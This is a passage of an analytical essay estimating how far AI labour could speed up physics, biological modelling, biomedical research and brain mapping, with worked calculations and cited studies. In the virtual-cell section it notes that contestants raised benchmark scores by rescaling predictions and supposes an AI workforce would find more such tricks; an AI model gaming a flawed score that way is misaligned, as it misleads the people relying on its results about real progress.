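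If AI saved a fifth of ITER's remaining assembly time, from the end of 2026 to 2034, it would save about a year and a half. If the later stages took as long as planned, operation with full fusion fuel would start in 2037 or 2038 instead of 2039, and the whole remaining project would go about 1.1 times as fast. No plausible saving in design or planning would allow that operation to start within five years.

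Better analysis can help more at the collider. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of collisions, so ten times the data makes a measurement about 3.2 times as precise. Physicists can sometimes get the same benefit by extracting more information from each collision. They particularly want to see pairs of Higgs bosons, which would show how the Higgs boson interacts with itself. In 2019, the teams at the two largest experiments expected their combined data from the upgraded collider to give a signal of about four standard deviations. By 2025, they expected more than seven, largely because their methods had improved.

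Since the signal grows with the square root of the data, raising it from four to seven by running longer would take (7/4)², or about three times as many collisions. Over six years, better methods therefore improved this one measurement about as much as tripling the data would have. The experiments don't report how many hours of work the improvement took, and gains this large can't continue forever, because each collision contains a limited amount of information. But the improvement is good evidence that skilled labour can partly replace machine time, as some of Forethought's interviewees expected for AI experiments.

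Some of that labour could go into analysing existing data. Bunches of protons cross inside the collider's detectors up to 40 million times a second, but the detectors can record only a few thousand of those crossings. Physicists have searched the recorded data for the particles they thought most likely, and a large AI workforce could carry out many searches that nobody has had time for. It couldn't recover the discarded collisions. Better software for selecting which collisions to keep would help with future data, but the upgraded collider should have been running for only about a year and a half by the end of 2031.

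Tabletop experiments are often limited by the number of hours that somebody is there to run the equipment. The News International reports that AI is already running experiments, and that in one case Claude ran a laser experiment on rubidium atoms overnight. A laboratory that works 24 hours a day instead of eight gets three times as many measurements from the same apparatus. The gain could be larger if AI also uses each result to choose the next measurement, and smaller if people still have to keep realigning mirrors or replacing parts.

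Tests of a drone's brakes are closer to this kind of experiment than to ITER, because a wind tunnel can produce a gust in seconds. An AI could search overnight for the gusts that make the drone brake worst.

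## Biological modelling

Biologists often have to wait for organisms to grow or respond to treatment. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, mice take several weeks to mature, and a patient in a drug trial may need months to show a benefit. Extra AI workers can't shorten these waits, but they may learn more from the resulting measurements.

How much added AI labour would help depends on the kind of model. The best models of protein shape drew on decades of suitable measurements. Whole-cell simulations lack many of the values their equations require. "Virtual cells", models that learn from data how a cell responds to a drug or a disabled gene, have been trained on only a small fraction of the possible experiments.

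### Fifty years of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. In a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes from the amino-acid sequence about as accurately as experiments measure them. The test used proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet released.

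DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds about 250,000. The archive's managers estimate that determining an average structure again would cost about $100,000, so replacing the whole collection would cost about $25 billion. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores. The model also used databases of related proteins from many species, because two positions in a chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein.

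Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, has called the result "a billion years of PhD time done in one year" (quoted in Blekhman, *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*). That works out to about five years for each of 200 million predicted structures. It overstates the saving, because $100,000 would not pay for five years of anybody's work, and nobody would have wanted most of those structures enough to measure them. Even a hundredth of the figure would be an enormous saving in labour. But DeepMind could achieve it only because other people had already made the measurements. A million expert modellers would almost certainly have failed to build AlphaFold in 1971, when they would have had only seven structures to learn from.

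### Simulating a whole cell

Whole-cell simulation starts from the chemistry inside a cell and calculates what happens next. JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose makers cut its genome down to 493 genes, is one of the simplest cells that can grow and divide. In 2022, Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of its cell cycle, which takes about 105 minutes, in three dimensions. By 2025, the group had simulated the complete cycle, including the copying of the chromosome and the split into two daughter cells. Each run took several days on two graphics processors, so the simulation was tens of times slower than the real cell.

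A human cell has perhaps 60,000 times the volume and takes about 14 times as long to divide. If the computing needed grew in proportion to both, one run would take about 800,000 times as much, or roughly three months on 100,000 graphics processors. This estimate is optimistic because a human cell is also far more complicated, but the largest AI companies do have that many processors. A body has some 30 trillion human cells, so the cell-by-cell simulation Dickson imagined is out of reach however many people work on it.

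Missing measurements are a bigger obstacle for a single cell. When the Illinois group built the 2022 model, nobody knew the function of about a fifth of the bacterium's genes. The group also had to borrow many reaction rates from other bacteria. In the full-cycle simulation, it used microscope images to guide changes in the cell's shape, because it couldn't derive those changes entirely from the molecules inside.

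A small example shows why cleverer analysis can't always fill such gaps. Suppose a cell makes a protein at a rate of *p* molecules per minute and breaks down a fraction *d* of them each minute. The number of molecules settles at *p*/*d*. If we measure 100 molecules, then *p* = 10 with *d* = 0.1 fits perfectly, and so does *p* = 100 with *d* = 1. Now a drug stops production. After *t* minutes, the number left is

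$$N(t) = 100\,e^{-dt},$$

so half the protein is gone after about seven minutes in the first case and after 42 seconds in the second. A thousand experts studying the original measurement could not tell which will happen. One technician who adds the drug and counts the molecules five minutes later could.

Labour does help when the measurements exist but nobody has put them together. In 2020, Markus Covert's group at Stanford combined decades of published data on the bacterium *E. coli* into a model with more than 19,000 parameter values, and found that the data contradicted one another. With the published figures, for instance, the cell's machinery for making RNA and protein was too slow for the cell to double as quickly as it really does. Finding such contradictions takes a lot of reading and calculation, which AI workers could do for many more organisms, but somebody would then have to repeat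 the doubtful measurements.

### Virtual cells and simple sums

A virtual cell predicts gene activity without simulating most of the cell's chemistry. It is trained on experiments in which biologists change the activity of one gene in many cells and then measure how active all the other genes are. The model receives data from untreated cells and the name of the altered gene, and predicts the activity of every gene after the change. Training adjusts the model until its predictions resemble the measurements. The main test is how well it predicts the effects of altering a gene, or a combination of genes, that was not altered in the training data.

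In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models against very simple rules. Part of their test used cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of two genes at once. The simplest useful rule adds the effects of the two separate changes on a logarithmic scale. If changing gene A doubles the activity of gene X and changing gene B halves it, the rule predicts that changing both leaves X's activity unchanged. None of the deep-learning models predicted more accurately than this rule, even though it can't predict interactions between genes.

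Other researchers replied that the usual accuracy measures are at fault. Altering most genes has a small effect, so a model that predicts nearly the same response every time can score well without having learned much. On measures that correct for this, some deep-learning models beat the simple rules.

The Arc Institute ran the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025 to try to settle such questions with a common test. The organisers altered 300 genes, one at a time, in human stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Competitors received the results for 150 genes and had to predict the rest. Successful entries tended to combine neural networks with simple statistical summaries. Some competitors also found that they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions, without making them more realistic. A large AI workforce would probably find many more such tricks if it worked towards a flawed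 score. As with turbulence, researchers need to agree on what a good model should do before they can use a thousand modellers well.

### How much faster could a biomedical project go?

Biological models need data from biomedical research, most of which isn't modelling. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could speed up a typical project. It divides the work into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, obtaining ethics approval and permits, carrying out the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and getting it published. It classes carrying out the experiment as physical and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

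They then reviewed the literature up to March 2025 and extracted 20 speed-up factors from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or very large. From the lower group, they estimated that current AI speeds up both physical and cognitive tasks about 2 times. From the upper group, they estimated that future AI needing little or no supervision would speed up physical tasks 25 times and cognitive tasks 100 times.

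The evidence for these figures varies widely in quality. Some studies measured a completed task, while others compared a computer's running time with someone's recollection of how long people take.

| Reported speed-up | What the machine did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 75–300 | Wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes | Wikipedia editors' reports of 10 to 40 hours |
| 120–140 | Compared gene activity between samples in 5 minutes | 10 to 12 hours, according to two university facilities |
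| About 40 | Ran 688 chemistry experiments in 8 days | An estimate of half a day each for a person working alone |
| 1.7 | Made 20 compounds in 72 hours | 120 hours by hand |
| 1–2 | Completed a protein engineering project in 6 months, with shipping delays | 6 to 12 months |

The upper rows mostly describe single steps, while the last row describes a whole project. The team behind that project thought they could have finished in two months with better planning, and in one or two weeks if the system had run continuously. Similarly, a company that rents out automated laboratories claims to produce publishable data 90 times as fast, but its customers' time to publication only halves, from about two years to one. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that successful cases are more likely to be published, and that many of the laboratory figures come from running experiments in parallel, which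 doesn't make any single experiment faster.

They also asked eight senior researchers to apply the large speed-up factors to projects they had led, all published in leading journals. All seven who answered on experiment design thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high, as did seven of eight for hypothesis generation. Seven of eight also rejected a 25-fold speed-up for carrying out experiments. They were more open to large gains in paperwork. Half of those who answered considered a 100-fold speed-up plausible for writing the paper, as did four of seven for ethics approval.

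Eight people are too few to establish much, but their doubts are more informative because they had seen a table of the published speed-ups before they answered, which would tend to push their answers up. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that an experiment on effects after three months lasts three months. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately. Most thought the need for people to set the direction of research would be a minor or insignificant limit.

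### Thinking, bench work and waiting

Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate the effect on a whole project by keeping biological waiting time separate, since no tool shortens it. In their main example, a 36-month project has 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of physical work and three months of waiting. With their largest speed-up factors, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and three of those months are waiting. If both kinds of work go twice as fast, it takes 19.5 months.

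Many projects involve more waiting than that. Take one that is 40% thinking, 40% bench work and 20% waiting for cells or animals. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast and bench work 25 times, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\frac{0.40}{100} + \frac{0.40}{25} + 0.20} = \frac{1}{0.22} \approx 4.5.$$

The shares are illustrative, so they are worth varying. The table also shows the results if only thinking speeds up and if both kinds of work merely double in speed. The first case is closer to Dickson's, which adds AI experts without robots.

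| Thinking / bench / waiting | Thinking 100×, bench 25× | Thinking 100×, bench unchanged | Both 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% / 45% / 10% | 8.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 70% / 10% / 20% | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% / 70% / 20% | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

When thinking and bench work take equal time, making thinking 100 times as fast saves no more time than doubling the speed of both. If both become very fast, the project takes little longer than the time spent waiting, almost regardless of how the work was split between thinking and the bench.

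The 25-fold gain at the bench is also much harder to get than extra reasoning from AI. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research, from implanting sensors in rodents' brains to making fuel capsules for nuclear fusion. They rarely trusted AI with such work, because one mistake can waste months and much of their skill is an unwritten sense of how things feel. Laboratory robots exist, but Hou and colleagues describe them as expensive, inflexible and uncommon in universities.

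Blekhman expects a smaller speed-up than any row of the table shows. If searching the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. But he counts only two of the nine tasks. The eight researchers said cognitive tasks had taken 73% of their time, or 52 of 72 months on average.

That 73% is probably too high as a measure of thinking, because it includes getting the paper published. According to studies Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review takes about 17 weeks, but a reviewer spends about six hours on each round. The rest is mostly waiting. AI reviewers could remove much of that wait if journals accepted them, but faster thinking by the researchers wouldn't.

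Blekhman is also right that a project can wait a long time before it begins; he puts the time from grant application to award at 12 to 18 months. If we add 15 months to the 36-month example, the largest factors cut the total from 51 months to 18.6, which is only 2.7 times as fast. A laboratory with other grants can work on something else in the meantime, so this delay slows an individual idea more than it slows the field.

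His best example is a start-up called Capable, which announced that it could go from an AI drug design to experimental data within 24 hours. By his count, only one of the six parts of its system was AI. The others included rapid chemical synthesis and tests on cells and mice, and the company had its own animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby. So some of the waiting in such projects is for people and paperwork rather than for biology, and a well-funded laboratory can remove it.

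### What AI has done with a laboratory attached

Several groups have now connected AI systems to real experiments. Co-Scientist, which Google built from several cooperating copies of its Gemini model, generates hypotheses, compares them through debates and improves the winners. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked it to find new uses for existing drugs. They gave cancer specialists 30 of its top suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and the specialists picked five for testing. Three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of these was binimetinib, a melanoma drug that had shown limited benefit in a trial on patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

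Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts again chose which to test, and one of the three, KIRA6, worked. It was tested on four kinds of leukaemia cell. It halved the survival of one kind at an eighteenth of the dose that did the same to non-cancerous cells. Against another, it was only slightly more effective than against the non-cancerous cells. Halving the survival of the other two took about five and ten times the dose that did so in non-cancerous cells, so the drug would be useless against them. Gottweis and colleagues stress that results in cell lines don't guarantee that a drug will help patients.

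In a study of liver scarring, people selected three of Co-Scientist's ideas about which gene regulators to target. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three corresponding types of drug reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown pieces of liver tissue. In a third test, Co-Scientist took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A research team had already found the same mechanism but had not yet published it. Co-Scientist reached the hypothesis much faster than a laboratory could have established it, but the team's experiments were needed to confirm it.

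These successes don't show how much better Co-Scientist's ideas were than the alternatives. When experts ranked its proposals against those of three other AI models on 11 problems, it had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggested including a few low-ranked candidates in the same drug tests to see whether they fail more often.

Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses the results and decides what to try next. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, in the following steps.

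1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. After reading about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 drugs.
2. People tested the top five. Robin had proposed fragments of light-sensing cells as the debris, but the laboratory used fluorescent beads because they were available.
3. Robin analysed the data, found that one drug worked and proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which people carried out.
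4. It suggested more drugs, and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Robin's analysis showed that ripasudil raised the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. Both showed an improvement, but the difference would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to pay for a trial. Such analyses involve choices about which cells to count, and Robin's results can vary from run to run, so people still need to check its work at this step.

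FutureHouse reports that a small team went from the idea of building Robin to submitting the paper in two and a half months. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues write in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the version published in Nature in May 2026 also included tests on cells taken directly from human eyes and a second drug with a different mechanism. Robin's makers told The Scientist in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that ripasudil needed more validation before anyone could consider it a viable treatment. A trial in patients would take far longer than everything Robin has done so far.

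The largest of these projects needed less human labour. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared them and measured how brightly the protein glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost fell 40% compared with the previous best and the amount of protein per litre rose 27%. The new cost was $422 per gram, which implies that the old one was about $700.

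OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) is good evidence that AI can run a long series of real experiments. It concludes that repeated experimentation is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. But the experiments used the protein-making machinery of cells without living cells, so nothing had to be grown, and the protein was a standard test case that is easy to measure. A laboratory studying ageing in mice would still have to wait two years for its mice to grow old, even with the same robots.

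Claims about autonomous laboratories also need checking. *A-Lab*, a system for making new inorganic materials, became famous in 2023, but a January 2026 correction revised the claims about how novel the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that the equipment can work together, not as evidence of how many new materials it made.

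### Could models replace the experiments?

All these calculations assume that biologists will keep doing the same experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that simulations will replace some of them, which could matter more than anything else in their study. Suppose that in the project with 20% waiting, the cells have to grow ten times because each experiment depends on the last. A model that replaced half of those rounds would halve both the waiting and the bench work, raising the speed-up from 4.5 to about 9. If the model replaced nine of the ten, the speed-up would be about 39.

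AlphaFold shows that a model can replace some measurements. Biologists now often look up a predicted protein structure when they would once have had to measure it or do without. But a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and anyone can compare a predicted shape with a measured one. A cell's response to a drug, by contrast, depends on the type of cell, the dose, the time since treatment and what else is happening to the cell. Measuring the activity of all its genes usually destroys the cell, so biologists can't observe the same cell before and after treatment.

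The number of possible experiments is also enormous. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make 200 million pairs. Testing every pair in one cell type at one moment, with 100 cells per pair, would take 20 billion cells. Tahoe-100M, one of the largest collections so far, has about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines treated with about 380 drugs, most of them at three doses. At an optimistic one cent per cell, testing all the pairs would cost $200 million, less than a hundredth of the replacement cost of the Protein Data Bank. That much funding is conceivable for one cell type, but adding a third gene would multiply the number of combinations by more than 6,000.

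Adding individual effects already predicts the results of many combinations quite well, so researchers don't need to test every one. The valuable experiments are those where addition fails, and a large AI workforce could help choose them. It could also recover data from old papers and laboratory records, especially data on failed experiments. Journals rarely publish these, so models are trained mostly on successful ones. Hebenstreit et al. and Gottweis et al. both describe this as a limitation of current systems.

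Whether a patient recovers also can't be determined from gene activity alone. To replace animal tests or clinical trials, a model would need data that link changes in cells to changes in tissues and then to people's health, including rare side effects. It would also have to predict correctly for laboratories, drugs and patients outside its training data. Hospitals already have some of the data needed, but much of it will exist only after researchers have followed patients for years.

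Dickson worries most about a new virus spreading among people. Researchers can't ethically collect the most direct data on such a virus, because they would have to infect people with it. They can study it in cells and animals and compare it with past outbreaks. More expert labour would help them make better use of that evidence, but they would still have to guess how the virus behaves in people.

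## Brain mapping

Brain mapping was Dickson's main example of a measurement that nobody could make in time. A detailed model of a person would have to start from the state of that person's brain. In 2024, a team from Google and Harvard published a map of about a millionth of a human brain, and the images alone took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

Brain mapping, unlike most biology, doesn't involve waiting for anything to grow. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that once tissue is chemically fixed, a laboratory can slice and image it at any pace. The slowest step has been proofreading, in which people correct the errors software makes when tracing neurons through the images. Proofreading takes practice and patience but little scientific insight, and thousands of people could do it at once. Expert-level AI labour should therefore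 speed up brain mapping more than most laboratory work.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a thin fibre called an axon. It passes signals to other neurons at points called synapses. To follow the thinnest fibres, researchers need images with a resolution of a few tens of nanometres or better. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project did this for roughly a cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

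| Step | What the MICrONS team did | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing and slicing | Cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, in 12 days | Instruments, and people to watch them |
| Imaging | Ran five electron microscopes for about six months | Instruments |
| Aligning | Fitted 95 million image tiles together | Computation, and damage to the slices |
| Tracing | Used neural networks to outline the cells and find 524 million synapses | Computation |
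| Proofreading | Made more than a million corrections | Labour |
| Labelling | Sorted the cells into types | Labour, and chemical data that the images lack |

The images took up two petabytes, which a large institute can store, so storage becomes a limit only for much larger pieces of brain.

Some of the labour in the first steps is hard for software to do. The team operated on 31 mice to get one brain good enough to image. People then watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. An AI could watch the machine, but a person would still have to fix it.

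Tracing software makes two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins two neurons together. In the larger part of the MICrONS volume, the software had merged 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects. 99% of the connections it assigned to dendrites were correct, but axons are thinner, and each took between 100 and 1,000 corrections. A full-time proofreader can extend axons at 400 to 600 places a week, so one axon takes between about a day and two weeks.

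Even a proofread neuron has some errors in its mapped connections, because separate software finds the synapses. The software missed about 11% of real synapses, and about 4% of the synapses it reported did not exist.

### What people have mapped so far

Researchers published the first connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986 after 16 years' work. The largest complete connectomes today are of adult fruit flies. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the FlyWire project's map of a female fly's brain. Research groups first proofread the neurons they were interested in, then teams at Princeton and Cambridge proofread most of the rest with help from volunteers.

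| Map | Volume | Neurons | Images | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain (2024) | About 0.02 mm³ | 139,255 | About 0.1 petabytes | All neurons, in about 23–35 person-years |
| Mouse visual cortex (2025) | About 0.9 mm³ | About 120,000 | 2 petabytes | Axons of 1,433 neurons and many dendrites, in up to 35 person-years |
| Human temporal cortex (2024) | About 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | 1.4 petabytes | 104 cells |

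The person-year estimate for the fly uses the 20 to 30 minutes per neuron that Schons gives in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The estimate for the mouse assumes a rate of 500 corrections a week for the roughly 880,000 that remain after subtracting those made by one automated tool. The true figure for the mouse is probably lower, since many corrections are quicker than extending an axon. *Autoproof* (2025), which describes software for automating this work, cites 50 to 100 person-years for a large reconstruction.

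Researchers have now also completed a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons. They have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains and used software to trace them, but Schons reported in 2026 that proofreading was still under way on the brain of a fish whose activity had also been recorded.

The two mammal maps are mostly unproofread. Cleaning up the axons of all 84,035 neurons that the MICrONS team has separated would take another 340 to 3,400 person-years at the same pace. The team says human labour is the largest cost of producing more such data, ahead of computing and materials.

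### Software that leaves fewer errors

Software is already replacing much of this labour, though so far it is mainly specialised programs and not general AI workers. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) presents a program that looks for biologically implausible shapes, such as an axon growing out of a dendrite. It made over 164,000 of the corrections in the MICrONS data. *Autoproof* learns from past human corrections and ranks places where two fragments may belong together. By starting at the top of its list, proofreaders could find 90% of the necessary joins with 20% of the usual effort. The remaining 10% would take the other 80% of the effort, so proofreaders would find about 36 times fewer joins per hour. On the male fly, the program's automatic joins saved about four person-years and made the connections 1.3 percentage points more complete.

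The largest reported improvement comes from PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025. It tests different ways of joining fragments and scores whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the latest methods have cut key error rates at least tenfold. Schons puts the reduction in human proofreading at about 80-fold.

Later gains have been smaller. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) trained a model called MoGen on 1,795 verified mouse axons and had it generate millions of artificial ones. Experts couldn't tell its axon fragments from real ones. PATHFINDER made 4.4% fewer errors when 10% of its training data came from MoGen. Januszewski and Rieger calculate that this would save 157 person-years in mapping a whole mouse brain, but they still call human checking the most time-consuming step.

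General AI models might take over some of the remaining checks, and *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this work. They would have to be very reliable, because proofreading has no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel to reject wrong answers. If an axon needs 500 corrections and an agent gets 99% of them right, five mistakes remain, and a single mistake can attach a long branch of another neuron's axon. A second copy of the agent could check the first, but it might misread the same blurred image.

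A newer method provides a more independent check by labelling the neurons themselves. Researchers deliver genes for several marker proteins into the living brain, so that each neuron makes its own random combination. After the animal's death, they soak the brain in a gel that swells to as much as 20 times its width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show details that once required electron microscopes. Coloured antibodies then show which proteins each neuron fragment contains.

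Suppose ten proteins are each present in a random half of the neurons, giving 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely combinations. If an axon breaks off at a damaged slice and 20 wrong fragments nearby could be mistaken for its continuation, the chance that any of them has the same combination as the axon is about 2%. In reality, faint or missing labels would cause more mistakes.

E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing this method as PRISM, calls it "self-proofreading". It projects that PRISM will cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least 100-fold, partly because light microscopes would do the imaging for a tenth of the price. These are the developer's own forecasts, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain this way. The method also can't be used on donated human brains, because the neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive.

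### How long would a mouse brain take?

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in 500 cubic millimetres. Schons says that proofreading one neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the whole brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million person-years. At the MICrONS rate of a day to two weeks per axon, it would take between 280,000 and 2.8 million person-years. The lowest figure is nine times the high estimate of all the work people have ever done on brain mapping.

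With PATHFINDER, the pace rises to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. The brain would then take

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{11}}{67{,}200} \approx 7.4 \text{ million hours},$$

or 3,700 person-years. Schons describes this as the speed at which the tool itself proofreads, but it is more likely the speed of a person correcting the tool's output. If 4.4% fewer errors save 157 person-years, as Januszewski and Rieger say, the total must be about 3,600 person-years, which is nearly the same. Both figures probably go back to Google's own measurements, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

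If an 80-fold saving leaves 3,700 person-years of work, the work would have taken about 300,000 person-years without it, which is near the bottom of the range above. If the true figure was 1.4 million, the same saving would leave 17,500.

Estimates of imaging time also vary. The five MICrONS microscopes took a total of about two and a half microscope-years to image 0.93 cubic millimetres. At that pace, a whole mouse brain would take about 1,350 microscope-years. According to Schons, Wellcome's 2023 report on mapping a mouse brain, *scaling connectomics*, assumed 20 electron microscopes working for five years, or 100 microscope-years. Those microscopes would have to be about 13 times as fast as the MICrONS ones, which may be realistic because newer microscopes scan with many beams at once.

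| Work | Total | Time with ordinary resources | Time with far more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading without PATHFINDER | 1.4 million person-years | 1,400 years for 1,000 people | 3.2 years for 100,000 AI copies |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER | 3,700–17,500 person-years | 4–18 years for 1,000 people | 3–15 days for 100,000 AI copies |
| Imaging | 100 microscope-years | 5 years for 20 microscopes | 1 year for 100 microscopes |

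With PATHFINDER and a fleet of AI proofreaders, imaging takes over as the slowest step. Wellcome thought the whole project might take up to 17 years. If the 12 years not spent on imaging went entirely on proofreading, and AI made it instantaneous, the project would go 3.4 times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come mostly from buying more microscopes. (At the MICrONS pace, 20 cutting machines would need about 11 months to slice the brain, and somebody would have to build and look after those too.)

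The costs have shifted in the same way. Wellcome put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at $7–21 billion. Dividing the proofreading estimate by 80 gives about $90–260 million, so the two costs are now similar, as Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude. If Wellcome's estimate and the 300,000 person-years describe the same work, Wellcome expected proofreaders to cost $12 to $35 an hour. At the $22.50 an hour from Anthropic's experiment, AI agents would be no cheaper. Their advantage would be that a laboratory could run 100,000 of them for a week, which it can't do with people.

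Better tracing software reduces the cost more than cheap labour does. At $22.50 an hour, AI agents would cost about $170 million for the work that remains after using PATHFINDER, compared with $63 billion for the original 2.8 billion hours. A large AI workforce might therefore do more for brain mapping by improving the software than by correcting its output. It could train and test the software on the million corrections in the MICrONS data.

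Schons now thinks mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million with PATHFINDER, protein labels and tissue expansion, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures are far below Wellcome's total from only three years earlier, but they depend on methods tested on small pieces of brain working on a whole one.

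The current projects are much smaller. Google Research is helping to map 2–3% of a mouse brain, around the hippocampus. This is one of 11 projects in a $150 million US National Institutes of Health programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of the brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. AI proofreaders could finish each batch almost as soon as the images arrived, but many axons would extend beyond the imaged region, and tracing them further would have to wait for the next batch.

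### A human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If the fragment that Google and Harvard mapped is a millionth of a brain, images of the whole brain at the same resolution would take up

$$1.4 \text{ petabytes} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1.4 \text{ zettabytes},$$

or 1.4 trillion gigabytes. The measured volume gives 1.7 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8, while Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* includes a diagram with a figure of hundreds of exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). The differences depend mainly on how finely one images the tissue and how many bytes one keeps for each point.

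If disks cost $20 a terabyte, storing 1.4 zettabytes of brain images would cost $28 billion, without backups. AI-based compression has shrunk such images by a factor of up to 128, which would cut the cost to about $220 million. Better software could therefore replace many of the disks, as long as the compressed images still show the thinnest axons.

Compression doesn't help with imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would need about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. They compare the necessary facilities to semiconductor factories. Better microscopes might be ten times as fast, but the project would still need about 3,000 of them, far more than any laboratory has.

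Proofreading would also become a bottleneck again. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. Multiplying PATHFINDER's 3,700 person-years by these factors gives 4.5 to 9 million person-years, which would take the fleet of 100,000 copies 10 to 20 years. So AI labour could be useful for mapping a human brain for a long time, unless the software improves by another factor of ten or more.

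The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals, but proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each of a rodent's larger neurons. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. Schons roughly estimates that the first human map would cost $100 billion.

### From a map to a working model

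A complete map would still not show how a brain behaves. Suppose that neuron C receives a connection from A, which excites it, and one from B, which inhibits it. C fires if

$$wA - vB \ge 1,$$

where *A* and *B* are 1 when those neurons are active and 0 when they aren't. If the strengths are *w* = 2 and *v* = 1, C fires whenever A does. If *v* is 2 instead, B can silence it. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. The number and size of the synapses give a rough idea of their strength, and software can often guess which chemical a neuron releases. But electron microscope images show very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a neuron responds. Hundreds of other signalling molecules also act on neurons without following the wiring.

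Researchers can sometimes infer the unknown properties of neurons and synapses if they know what a circuit is for. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from wiring data, then adjusted the unknown properties of individual neurons and synapses until the model could detect motion. The activity it then predicted agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is impressive evidence that wiring constrains activity, but the researchers also needed to know the circuit's task. For most of the brain, nobody can describe the task precisely enough to train a model on it.

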